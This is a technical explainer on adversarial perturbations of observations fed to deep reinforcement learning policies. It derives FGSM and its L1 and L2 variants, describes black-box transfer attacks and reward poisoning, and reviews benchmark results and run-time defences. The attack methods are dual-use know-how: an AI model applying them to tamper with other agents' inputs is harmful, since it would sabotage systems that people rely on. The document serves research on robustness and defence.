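# Adversarial attacks on reinforcement learning policies: why stable algorithms such as TRPO and A3C do not prevent sharp losses, and what the defences achieve

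## Trained policies and altered observations

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring a high total reward. The agent learns a policy, which is a rule that maps what it observes to an action, or to a probability for each available action. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network. The adversarial attacks discussed here alter the input to a trained network without changing the network itself. The alteration is often too small for a person to notice, but it makes the network pick bad actions. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, were the first to try this on trained policies. They attacked policies trained to play four Atari games with three algorithms, DQN, TRPO and A3C. The TRPO and A3C policies were somewhat more resistant,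 but all three kinds lost much of their reward.

### Pong as a decision problem

Pong, one of those four games, is a simple version of table tennis. In the standard software version, documented on Farama Foundation's *Pong* page, the agent moves the right paddle and the computer moves the left. The six joystick actions amount to moving up, moving down or staying still. The agent gains a point when the ball passes the opponent's paddle and loses one when it passes its own. According to 8bitmp3's *Tutorial Policy Gradients Deep RL with Pong from Scratch*, the first player to reach 21 points wins, so the total reward of a game lies between −21 and +21.

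The usual mathematical model for such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a reward function $R$, transition probabilities $p(s' \mid s, a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state $s'$ depends only on the current state $s$ and the action $a$, not on how the game got there. The discount factor makes later rewards count for less. The return from time $t$ is

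$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

so that with $\gamma = 0.99$ a point won fifty decisions from now counts for about 0.6 of a point won at once.

The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return for an agent that starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$. The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$, regardless of $\pi$, and then follows $\pi$. The advantage of an action is the difference $Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$. If the ball is about to reach the bottom of the screen and the paddle is just above it, "down" has a much higher Q-value than "up", which loses the point. While the ball is still travelling towards the opponent, the Q-values are similar because there is time to correct a wrong move.

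In Pong, the emulator keeps the true state of the game in 128 bytes of memory, but the agent normally gets only the picture. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that a single picture does not fully describe the situation, since it does not show, for example, which way the ball is moving. They therefore fed their network the last four frames, in grey and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, which makes 28,224 numbers. Huang and colleagues used the same format, with brightness scaled to run from 0 to 1. Most of the literature calls this stack of frames "the state" and does not mention the emulator's memory, but the difference matters for attacks because an attacker can change the frames without moving the ball.

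### Four learning algorithms

DQN (deep Q-network), the method of that 2013 paper, trains a network to estimate the Q-value of every action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Its Pong player averaged 20 points, compared with −20.4 for random play and −3 for an expert human. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) introduced TRPO in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*. It adjusts the action probabilities directly and limits how far they can move in one update. A3C comes from Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Several copies of the agent play in parallel and jointly update one set of weights, which yields both a policy and an estimate of the value function. In PPO, the successor to TRPO, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) replaced TRPO's explicit limit with a simpler objective that removes the incentive for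 large updates, as described in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO became the default for large-scale applications, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

A DQN policy is deterministic, so the same frames always produce the same action, although Mnih and colleagues did mix in 5% random actions when they measured its scores. TRPO, A3C and PPO train stochastic policies, in which the network outputs action probabilities and the agent samples from them. For simulated robots controlled by continuous motor commands, the PPO network outputs the mean of a normal distribution, and the agent samples around it. An altered image therefore either changes a DQN policy's action or has no effect at that step, whereas it changes a stochastic policy's action probabilities by varying amounts.

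### The state-adversarial MDP

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, formally modelled the attack as a state-adversarial MDP. This is an ordinary MDP with a perturbation set $B(s)$ for every state $s$, containing the observations that an attacker may present in place of $s$. The attacker is a function $\nu$ that picks one of them, $\nu(s)$. The policy then chooses its action from $\pi(a \mid \nu(s))$, and the environment continues from the true state $s$.

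Suppose the ball in Pong is heading for the bottom of the screen. The emulator draws it correctly, but the attacker changes some pixel values before the frames reach the network. The network then gives "up" the highest score, so the paddle moves up and the ball passes underneath it. The emulator draws the next frame from the true positions, and the attacker can alter that frame too.

For a fixed policy and a fixed attacker, let $V^{\pi,\nu}(s)$ be the value of state $s$ under attack, and let $r(s,a)$ be the average immediate reward for taking action $a$ in $s$. Then

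$$V^{\pi,\nu}(s)=\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid\nu(s))\Big(r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V^{\pi,\nu}(s')\Big).$$

In this equation, the attacker changes only the input to $\pi$, while the transitions and rewards still use $s$. The policy and attacker together therefore amount to a single, worse policy, and the ordinary theory applies. The worst-case return of a policy is its expected reward against the most damaging $\nu$ that the sets $B(s)$ allow. Zhang and colleagues proved that for a fixed policy one can compute this return by putting a minimum over $B(s)$ in front of the right-hand side and applying the equation repeatedly until the values converge. Exact computation is infeasible with 28,224 pixels per observation, so experimenters run particular attacks instead. Apart from sampling noise, the reward left after any of these attacks is never lower than the worst-case return.

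The model assumes that the attacker's choice depends only on the current state and follows a rule that stays fixed during play. Most attacks on frozen networks fit this assumption. An attacker who remembers earlier frames and plans around them does not, and Zhang and colleagues left that case open. The model also differs from the standard theory of partial observation, which treats the sensor as noisy and gives each misreading a fixed probability, because here the attacker picks the misreading that does the most damage.

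Some standard results about MDPs fail when an attacker can alter the observations. In an ordinary MDP, for any stochastic policy there is a deterministic one at least as good. Zhang and colleagues constructed a three-state adversarial MDP in which some stochastic policies beat every deterministic one. No policy in it is best in every state, so the designer has to trade one state's value against another's. The best ordinary policy takes action 2 in state 1 and action 1 in the other two. An attacker who shows state 2 in place of state 1, and state 1 in place of the others, makes every action wrong and reduces the total reward to zero. A policy that picks its actions at random still collects some reward because it doesn't use the observations.

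An agent can also resist attacks on the screen simply by ignoring it. Atari games are entirely deterministic, according to the Farama Foundation's *Environments* page, so an agent can score well by memorising a sequence of button presses. (The current version of the software repeats the previous action with 25% probability to prevent this.) A sensible test therefore reports both the clean reward, which the policy earns without an attacker, and the attacked reward, which it earns with one. For an ordinary DQN player of Pong, Zhang and colleagues measured a clean reward of 21 and an attacked reward of −21, with no pixel changed by more than 1/255 of the brightness range.

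### Norms and budgets

The figure 1/255 is a budget, usually written $\epsilon$ (epsilon). It limits the size of the change $\eta = \nu(s) - s$, and "size" can mean several things:

- The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single input, $\max_i |\eta_i|$.
- The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, $\sqrt{\sum_i \eta_i^2}$.
- The L1 norm is the sum of all the changes, $\sum_i |\eta_i|$.

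The most common perturbation set is the L-infinity ball, $B(s)=\{\hat s : \|\hat s - s\|_\infty \le \epsilon\}$. Since images normally store brightness in 256 levels, $\epsilon = 1/255$ lets the attacker change every pixel by one level.

Huang and colleagues used all three norms with matched budgets. For $d$ inputs, the budgets were $\epsilon$ in L-infinity, $\epsilon\sqrt d$ in L2 and $\epsilon d$ in L1, which are the sizes of a change of $\epsilon$ to every input under each norm. For the Atari format and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the L-infinity attacker can shift each input by about a quarter of a brightness level. The L2 budget is 0.168, enough to change one pixel by about 43 levels if the others stay the same. The L1 budget is about 28, enough to turn 28 pixels from black to white. In one of their Pong examples, the L1 attack drew a fake ball below the real one.

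The same $\epsilon$ gives an attacker different amounts of freedom under different norms. Every change that fits the L-infinity budget also fits the matching L2 budget, and every change that fits the L2 budget also fits the L1 budget, so an ideal L1 attacker does at least as well as the other two. Budgets also do not carry over between tasks. Zhang and colleagues allowed 0.075 for a simulated hopping robot, nearly twenty times their Atari figure, but the robot's inputs are a few normalised readings of its state rather than pixels.

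### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has the target network's weights and can compute exactly how each input affects its output. A black-box attacker lacks the weights, but researchers differ on what access it has instead. *Adversarial Examples*, a survey by Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), describes the black-box attacker as like an ordinary customer of an online service, who submits inputs and sees the outputs. Huang and colleagues instead gave the attacker access to the game simulator. This attacker trains a separate policy for the same game, computes altered frames that fool it, and relies on those frames also fooling the target. In the easier variant, the attacker knows the target's learning algorithm and network design but not its random starting weights. In the harder variant, it doesn't know the algorithm either.

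### Other ways to attack an agent

Altered observations are among the most studied attacks on deep reinforcement learning, according to the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025). There are other kinds of attack, and a defence against one kind may not protect against the others.

An attacker could interfere with the joystick, so that the paddle does something else when the network chooses "down". *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes such a method, which spreads its changes to the actions over several time steps. The attacker could also change the physics, for example by making the ball faster. The agent's observations are then accurate, but the environment behaves differently from the one it trained in. The older theory of robust MDPs covers this case. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental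 State Perturbation* (2025) presents a related attack, which rearranges the environment into a state that the original environment could have produced.

Poisoning happens earlier, while the agent is still learning. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) lists false rewards, tampered actions and manipulated transitions as common forms of poisoning. A Pong agent that received a point for every miss would learn to miss and keep missing even on unaltered frames.

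*Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025) summarises work by Gleave and colleagues showing that, in zero-sum games, an attacker can defeat a trained agent by choosing how its opponent behaves. This worked even on agents that had trained against copies of themselves to become robust to opponents. The hostile opponent changes the true state of the game through legal moves, and the victim's observations are accurate throughout.

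Partly for this reason, some researchers think that altered observations are the wrong threat to worry about. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that such attacks are highly impractical because the attacker would have to monitor and overwrite the agent's inputs during play. This objection seems fair for deliberate intrusions. Huang and colleagues had suggested that paint on a road might confuse a self-driving car without any access to its electronics, but they did not test it. Zhang and colleagues give a better reply, which is that sensors make errors even without an attacker, and a car that relies on a slightly wrong satellite position can drive into a wall. The attack then represents the worst error within a known tolerance. Real errors will seldom be that harmful, so the worst-case return is a lower bound on performance but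 a poor prediction of it.

### Two meanings of "robust"

The papers on these algorithms use "robust" to mean that training works reliably across different tasks or settings, which does not imply that the trained policies withstand such attacks. In the PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues define the word as "successful on a variety of problems without hyperparameter tuning", where hyperparameters are the settings a researcher fixes before training starts. The abstract of the TRPO paper reports "robust performance" across simulated swimming, hopping, walking and Atari games. For A3C, Mnih and colleagues trained on five games with 50 different learning rates and random starting weights. They found a wide range of learning rates that gave good scores, with almost no runs in that range collapsing to zero, and concluded that the algorithm is "quite robust to learning rates and initial random weights".

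All of this is evidence of what is better called training stability, meaning that a policy improves steadily during training and does not collapse from one update to the next. Input robustness means that a finished policy keeps its reward when someone slightly alters its observations. The 50 A3C runs on each game varied the learning rate and the starting weights, but always used unaltered frames from the emulator.

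## The 2017 experiment on DQN, TRPO and A3C policies

Huang and colleagues altered the Atari frames with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that needs little computation and that researchers had already used on image classifiers. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) derives it from the simple case of a model that only adds up weighted inputs.

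### The fast gradient sign method

Such a model gives an input $x$ the score $g(x)=w^\top x=\sum_i w_i x_i$. If an attacker adds a change $\eta$, the score becomes

$$g(x+\eta)=w^\top x+w^\top\eta .$$

The attacker may move each input by at most $\epsilon$ and wants to maximise $w^\top\eta$. Each term $w_i\eta_i$ depends on only one input, so the best choice is to move every input by the full $\epsilon$, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, which gives $\eta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. The score then rises by $\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|=\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the average size of a weight.

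An Atari observation has $n = 84\times84\times4 = 28{,}224$ inputs. With an average weight size of 0.01 and a budget of 0.001, the score rises by

$$0.001\times0.01\times28{,}224\approx0.28 .$$

Each input contributes about 0.00001 to this shift in the score. With 100 inputs instead of 28,224, the same budget and weights would move the score by 0.001. The shift grows with the number of inputs, even though the largest change to any one input stays the same.

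Random noise of the same size does far less, because most of its contributions cancel. If every weight has size 0.01 and a coin toss decides whether each input moves up or down by 0.001, the typical shift is about 0.0017, 168 times smaller than FGSM's. Random noise is therefore a much easier test of a policy than FGSM.

A neural network is not a weighted sum, but FGSM treats it as one in the neighbourhood of the current input. Let $J(\theta,x,y)$ be the loss of a network with weights $\theta$ on input $x$ with target output $y$. For a small change,

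$$J(\theta,x+\eta,y)\approx J(\theta,x,y)+\eta^\top\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x J$ now plays the part of $w$, and the attack is

$$\eta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

The attacker needs one forward pass and one backward pass through the network. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such a crude approximation works because designers choose nearly linear components to make networks easier to train. The Atari networks use a common example, a unit that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

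Huang and colleagues derived versions for the other two norms from the same approximation. With $d$ inputs:

- The L2 attack follows the gradient itself rather than its signs, $\eta=\epsilon\sqrt d\;\nabla_xJ/\|\nabla_xJ\|_2$.
- The L1 attack ranks the inputs by the size of their gradient and pushes the highest-ranked ones to the end of their range, until it has used up the budget $\epsilon d$.

On a linear score, the L-infinity, L2 and L1 attacks produce shifts of $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, $\epsilon\sqrt d\,\|w\|_2$ and $\epsilon d\max_i|w_i|$, if the inputs have room to move. When all the weights are the same size, all three shifts equal 0.28 in the example above. The shifts differ widely when a few inputs have much larger weights than the rest. Suppose 28 inputs have weights of size 0.05 and can each move through the full brightness range. The L1 attacker uses nearly the whole budget on them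 and shifts the score by 1.4, five times the earlier 0.28.

### A loss function for policies

For a classifier, $J$ measures how far the output is from the correct label. A frame of Pong has no correct label, so Huang and colleagues used the policy's own preferred action $a^*$, the one to which it gives the most weight, as the target. The loss is then

$$J=-\log\pi(a^*\mid x),$$

and raising it makes the preferred action less likely. This assumes that the policy plays well, since pushing a bad player away from its favourite move might help it.

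The attack's loss function does not specify which action should replace the preferred one, so in Pong some perturbations can merely swap one joystick action for another with the same effect. The attack also treats every frame alike, whether the ball is about to reach the paddle or has just left it. An attacker who tries to reduce the reward directly can do more damage, so the measured drops in performance probably understate how fragile the policies were.

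DQN needed special treatment. A DQN policy puts all its weight on the action with the highest Q-value, and a minute change to the input nearly always leaves that choice as it was. The gradient of the loss is therefore zero for almost every input, which gives FGSM no direction to follow, and a careless experimenter could conclude that the policy is immune. To avoid this, Huang and colleagues converted the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax,

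$$p(a)=\frac{e^{Q(x,a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(x,b)}},$$

and computed the gradient from those. Only the attacker used the softmax, and the policy itself played as before. Working out the gradient gives

$$\nabla_xJ=\sum_b p(b)\,\big(\nabla_xQ(x,b)-\nabla_xQ(x,a^*)\big),$$

so the attack raises the Q-values of the alternatives relative to the preferred action and concentrates on the alternatives that were already close.

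### Games, policies and training

The four games were Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders, which Huang and colleagues chose for variety. In Chopper Command and Space Invaders, the player faces several enemies at once. All three algorithms trained the same network architecture, which had two convolutional layers with 16 and 32 filters and a fully connected layer of 256 units. Each action lasted four frames.

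For each pairing of game and algorithm, the team trained five policies from different random starting weights. They kept up to three that scored within 80% of the best over the last ten training iterations. Fewer than three qualified in some pairings, and only one did for A3C on Seaquest. The comparison therefore covers at most 36 policies. Each reported result is an average over ten episodes, without discounting.

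The TRPO and A3C policies each trained for 200 million steps, which took one and a half to two days. For DQN, the paper gives only the duration, two days on a different type of machine. The amount of training may therefore have differed considerably among the three kinds of policy.

### What the attacks did

Every kind of policy lost a large part of its reward in every game. In many cases, an L-infinity budget of 0.001 cut the reward by half or more. In one Pong frame, a change too small to survive conversion to an ordinary image file turned a good DQN move into a miss.

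For the same $\epsilon$, the L1 attacks did the most damage, by changing a few pixels a lot. This agrees with the linear calculation, since some pixels in these games (those around the ball, for instance) matter far more than the background. L1 changes are also the easiest to see, so Huang and colleagues recommended them only where the attacker does not need to hide.

DQN policies were the most susceptible, especially to L-infinity attacks on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. The idea that TRPO and A3C offer some protection comes from this result.

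### Transfer between policies and algorithms

For their black-box tests, Huang and colleagues used one policy to compute the altered frames and then fed them to another. They tried every combination of their top policies on the same game, first within one algorithm and then across algorithms.

The attacks weakened as the attacker's knowledge shrank. Adversarial frames computed on the target policy itself worked best, followed by those from another policy trained with the same algorithm and then by those from a different algorithm. Even frames from a different algorithm cut the reward substantially in most games, especially with larger perturbation budgets. With the L1 norm, transfer across algorithms was nearly as damaging as direct access for most pairings of game and algorithm. One plausible reason is that a large change to a few pixels can create an object that matters to any policy playing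 the game, such as the fake ball in Pong, while the effect of a faint pattern over the whole screen depends more on the details of one network.

These results also suggest that policies trained with different algorithms rely on some of the same features of the screen. The team had thought the features might differ, because each learner collects its own training data. If the networks had little in common, frames that fool a DQN policy would be mostly harmless to a TRPO policy.

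Other experiments also found transfer, though less evenly. Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, trained two DQN networks on the same stored game experience and found that more than 70% of the changes that fooled the first also affected the second. The shared experience probably made transfer easier. *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (2020) compares policies for simulated robots. On the one-legged Hopper, 98% of the adversarial states for a PPO policy also worked against a policy trained with A2C, a close relative of A3C, but only 13% worked in the other direction. Transfer was rarer on another robot, HalfCheetah. The success of an attacker who has to work from a substitute policy can therefore depend on which substitute it trains.

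### Is DQN really the weakest?

The evidence for this ranking is weak. The experiment tested at most three policies for each combination of game and algorithm, and policies trained with the same algorithm can differ just because they started from different weights. On Seaquest, one of the three games where DQN looked worst, the A3C result comes from a single policy.

How the policies choose actions may explain part of the difference. DQN takes the action with the highest Q-value, however narrow its lead. Suppose the better of two actions leads by 0.1 and the attack shifts the gap by 0.28, as in the worked example. A DQN policy then takes the worse action every time. A stochastic policy with the same lead, measured in the scores that feed its softmax, chooses the better action 46% of the time instead of 52%. If the lead is 3, the DQN policy is unaffected and the stochastic one drops from 95%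 to 94%. DQN could therefore look more fragile in games with many close decisions, even if all the networks were equally sensitive to altered pixels. A simple check would be to make the TRPO and A3C policies always take their most likely action and repeat the attack.

The softmax in the DQN attack adds another uncertainty. TRPO and A3C trained their networks to output probabilities, so their loss has a natural scale. Q-values are predictions of reward, and the attacker chose to pass them through a softmax without rescaling. The attack targets all the alternative actions when the Q-values are close together, but concentrates on the one with the second-highest Q-value when they are far apart. Another scaling could have made the DQN policies look more or less robust.

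The finding that all three kinds of policy are vulnerable still stands. TRPO limits how much each update can change the policy during training, but that alone is unlikely to keep the finished policy steady when the pixels change.

### What the attacker has to control

The budget of 0.001 is only a quarter of a brightness level, so rounding the altered frames to the 256 levels of an 8-bit image makes them identical to the originals. Huang and colleagues presented this as evidence of how subtle the attack is. It also means that the attacker cannot work through the screen, the camera or an image file, and has to change the numbers after the software has converted them to decimals and before they reach the network.

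Any L-infinity budget below about 0.002, which is half a level, has this limitation. It does not affect larger budgets or L1 attacks, which change a few pixels by many levels. The objection also does not apply to DQN's weakness in Pong, because Zhang and colleagues used a budget of one full level.

In *CopyCAT*, Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2019) objected to a different assumption, that the attacker can rewrite frames already in the agent's memory, which they considered too strong for realistic settings. Three of the four frames in an Atari observation are already stored when the newest one arrives. FGSM computes a new change for all four, so the attacker must be able to alter the stored frames, and an attacker with that much access could replace them altogether.

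Tekgul and Marchal (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, accepted the memory objection and looked for an attack that doesn't need the memory. They computed a single pattern in advance and added it to each incoming frame. Against a DQN player of Pong, with a budget of 0.01, this lowered the score from 21 to −19.8, while FGSM lowered it to −21. Both methods were fast enough. FGSM took 1.3 milliseconds per observation against this player, and the attacker had about 16 available. So the memory objection applies to FGSM as Huang and colleagues used it, but it gives the policies little protection.

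### Later comparisons of algorithms

Tekgul and Marchal also tested PPO and A2C alongside DQN, on Pong, Breakout and Freeway. Random noise caused no significant drop. At a budget of 0.01, FGSM and the other attacks they tried destroyed the performance of every agent except the PPO agent on Freeway. One exception among nine agents does not establish that PPO is more robust, particularly since PPO failed on the other two games.

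*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to repeating the 2017 comparison. It uses the same network design and adds PPO to the original three algorithms. The table gives the average reward without an attack and under white-box FGSM for the four games that Huang and colleagues used.

| Game | DQN | A3C | TRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
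| Chopper Command | 3,556 → 401 | 3,864 → 468 | 3,615 → 470 | 3,843 → 469 |
| Pong | 19.8 → −20.3 | 21.0 → −20.4 | 20.6 → −20.5 | 21.0 → −19.6 |
| Seaquest | 2,385 → 17 | 2,857 → 65 | 1,857 → 78 | 2,108 → 74 |
| Space Invaders | 1,005 → 124 | 1,185 → 136 | 1,456 → 138 | 1,653 → 149 |

In Pong, all four policies went from winning almost every point to losing almost every point. In the other three games, every policy lost at least 87% of its reward. DQN lost the largest share in Seaquest (99%) but the smallest in Space Invaders (88%), although Huang and colleagues had found it especially weak in both.

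This comparison also has problems. He and colleagues state an L2 limit of 1.5 for their new attack, or about 0.009 per input if spread evenly, but no separate limit for FGSM. If FGSM had a similar limit, it was roughly nine times the 0.001 used in 2017. A limit large enough to ruin every policy hides differences that a smaller one might reveal. Several of the paper's black-box figures also match the white-box ones to the last digit, which suggests an error in compiling the tables. The white-box figures are good evidence that no algorithm escapes sharp losses, but they are weak evidence about which algorithm is most robust.

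Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance*, compared A2C and PPO on nine Atari games, using trained agents from a public collection. Each agent played 100 games, and FGSM attacks began halfway through. As a control, the same agent played with the same random seeds and no attack, so the difference between the two runs measures the attack's effect on performance. Under constant attack, PPO did as badly as A2C or worse. The gap was especially large in Qbert and Space Invaders at the highest attack budgets. In Asteroids and Road Runner, the A2C agent lost nothing and may have gained slightly.

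When the attacker altered only some frames, chosen at random, the order reversed and PPO had higher forecast scores, though the uncertainty ranges overlapped in every game but Pong. Fujimoto and colleagues suggest that PPO agents recover better between attacks, which fits with their higher scores in all these games without attacks.

That higher starting point also complicates the first result, because the study measured the total reward lost. An agent that falls from 400 points to 50 loses more than one that falls from 200 to 50, but it ends up no worse. Part of PPO's apparent weakness may therefore reflect how well it played before the attack. The ten random seeds per result varied the games played but not the training, so the study compares particular agents more than algorithms. The attack sizes are also hard to compare with those in the other experiments without knowing the pixel scale.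 Performance dropped clearly from $\epsilon = 0.5$ upwards, which is half the brightness range if pixels run from 0 to 1, but only about 0.002 of it if they run from 0 to 255.

A2C did better than PPO on most of these Atari games under constant attack, whereas on the Hopper robot the PPO policy resisted most of the attacks that fooled the A2C policy. Which algorithm does better seems to depend on the task, the individual policy and how the experimenter measures performance. These comparisons therefore give little support for choosing an algorithm for its resistance to altered inputs.

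### The RoAd-RL benchmark

A score that barely changes under attack can also mislead. In *RoAd-RL* (June 2026), Mohan, Kriegl and Schön presented a software library and benchmark meant to make such comparisons reproducible. They trained DQN, PPO and SAC (soft actor-critic, an algorithm for continuous control) on two tasks with few inputs. In LunarLander, the agent lands a spacecraft using 8 inputs, and in Highway, it drives among other cars using 25. They attacked each agent with FGSM, with PGD, which repeats small gradient steps, and with JSMA, which changes only the most influential inputs. They ran each combination of agent, attack and defence for 600 episodes across five budgets from 0 to 0.05.

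The benchmark averages the reward over the budgets and divides it by the reward without an attack, so a score of 1 means no loss. The undefended LunarLander agents scored as follows.

| Agent | FGSM | PGD | JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0.793 | 0.848 | 0.920 |
| SAC | 0.967 | 0.590 | 0.802 |
| PPO | 1.282 | 1.428 | 1.471 |

Mohan and colleagues warn against taking PPO's improvement under attack at face value. Their PPO agent had learned the task poorly, with a best average reward of 122.5 in training, compared with 273.4 for DQN and 286.0 for SAC. The 2017 loss function was designed for a competent policy. FGSM pushes a policy away from its preferred action, which for a weak policy is often a mistake, so the push can help. Dividing the gain by a low clean reward then makes it look larger.

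On Highway, the PPO agent scored exactly 1.000 in all 21 combinations of attack and defence in the results. The most likely explanation is that it ignored its input and always took the same action, which would produce these scores without any robustness. Some of the defences distorted the observations so heavily that the SAC agent on the same task dropped to 0.153, and a PPO agent that used its observations would probably have reacted to at least some of these changes. Mohan and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they could by feeding the agent a fixed observation and checking whether its reward changes.

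### Defences that did more harm than the attacks

The defences in RoAd-RL work at run time, cleaning up each observation before it reaches the network without changing the trained policy. The mildest, temporal smoothing, averages the last three observations. On LunarLander, it raised SAC's score under PGD from 0.590 to 0.752 but barely changed DQN's score under FGSM (0.793 to 0.805).

Other defences were worse than having none. Feature squeezing, which rounds each input to 4 bits, lowered the DQN score under FGSM to 0.547. Rounding can remove faint changes in a picture, but with only eight inputs it also discards information needed to control the lander. Outlier clipping, which pulls in readings that differ sharply from recent ones, lowered the score to −0.453, and a detector that replaces suspicious observations with the last one classified as clean lowered it to −2.018. A negative score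 means that the average reward was below zero. Both methods treat sudden changes as signs of an attack, but a spacecraft or a car can produce such changes simply by moving.

Smoothing can also lower the score. The undefended SAC agent on Highway scored 1.002 under FGSM, so it had nothing to gain from a defence, and smoothing cut its score to 0.541. This result does not fit the abstract's claim that smoothing "consistently achieves strong performance". Anyone who adds such a filter should measure the clean reward with the filter in place before testing any attack. The attacks in RoAd-RL also computed their gradients through the policy alone, without the filter. An attacker who knew about the smoothing could apply the same change to several observations in a row, and averaging would remove very little of it.

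## Why stable training does not make a policy robust to its inputs

TRPO, PPO and A3C all include mechanisms that stabilise training. TRPO and PPO limit how far one update moves the policy, while A3C reduces the noise in the data used for each update. These mechanisms control how the weights change during training. An attacker changes the input, not the weights, so a policy that never collapsed during training can still react sharply to a small change in its observations.

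### What TRPO limits

Suppose an old policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ has played a batch of games, and the algorithm must now choose new weights. Let $G(\pi)$ be the expected discounted reward of a policy over an episode. For any new policy,

$$G(\pi_{\text{new}})=G(\pi_{\text{old}})+\sum_s\rho_{\text{new}}(s)\sum_a\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)\,A_{\text{old}}(s,a),$$

where $A_{\text{old}}$ is the advantage under the old policy and $\rho_{\text{new}}(s)$ is the discounted number of times that the new policy visits state $s$. The batch contains only the old policy's games, so it gives no direct estimate of $\rho_{\text{new}}$. Schulman and colleagues put $\rho_{\text{old}}$ in its place and called the result a surrogate, written $L(\pi_{\text{new}})$ here. In Pong, the surrogate gives a new policy credit for reaching a ball that the old one missed, but it takes no account of the unfamiliar positions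 that the longer rally leads to. The error is negligible for a tiny update and can be large for a big one.

To bound the error, they used the total variation distance, which measures how far two probability distributions differ on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$D_{TV}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_a|p(a)-q(a)|.$$

If one policy moves up with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.6, and both otherwise move down, the distance is 0.1. Let $\alpha$ be the largest distance between the old and new policies in any state, and let $A_{\max}$ be the largest advantage, in absolute value, of any action in any state. Then

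$$G(\pi_{\text{new}})\ \ge\ L(\pi_{\text{new}})-\frac{4A_{\max}\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2 .$$

The square comes from the proof, which runs both policies with the same random numbers so that in any state they choose the same action with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The surrogate correctly accounts for their first disagreement, so it is wrong only when they disagree at least twice, and the probability of that shrinks with $\alpha^2$.

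The algorithm itself uses a different measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$. It is zero when the distributions match, has no upper limit, and is never smaller than the square of the total variation distance. The bound therefore becomes

$$G(\pi_{\text{new}})\ \ge\ L(\pi_{\text{new}})-C\max_s D_{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot\mid s)\big),\qquad C=\frac{4A_{\max}\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

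When the new policy equals the old one, the right-hand side equals $G(\pi_{\text{old}})$. Any update that raises the right-hand side therefore raises the true reward by at least as much. Training would be stable for an algorithm that followed this rule with exact advantages, in the sense that no update would lower the true reward.

The penalty is too heavy to use. With a discount factor of 0.99, $C$ is 39,600 times $A_{\max}$, and the updates would be tiny. Schulman and colleagues replaced the penalty with a fixed limit $\delta$ on the KL divergence. A limit on the largest divergence would mean one constraint for every state, so they also switched to the average over the states that the old policy visits:

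$$\text{maximise } L(\pi_{\text{new}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_{\text{old}}}\big[D_{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot\mid s))\big]\le\delta .$$

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) could compare its limit on the average policy change across states with a stricter limit on the largest change in any state only on cart-pole, a simple task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. The policy learned somewhat more slowly under the stricter limit, but the overall effect was similar. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) and *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later showed that the average limit also bounds how much reward a single update can lose.

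Huang and colleagues set the limit $\delta$ to 0.01, as in the original TRPO experiments. For a choice between two equally likely actions, a divergence of 0.01 lets the probability of one rise from 50% to about 57%. Because the limit applies to an average, it also allows a divergence of 1 at one visit in a hundred if the policy does not change at the other ninety-nine. Each TRPO policy in the 2017 experiment went through 2,000 such updates. The limit on each update does not cap the total change, because a policy has to be able to go from random to skilled.

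### What PPO's clipping keeps

PPO works with the ratio $r=\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)$ for each action in the batch. With an advantage estimate $\hat A$, each decision adds this term to the objective:

$$\min\big(r\hat A,\ \text{clip}(r,\,1-c,\,1+c)\,\hat A\big).$$

The clip function keeps the ratio between $1-c$ and $1+c$. The clip range $c$ is usually 0.2 and is unrelated to an attacker's budget.

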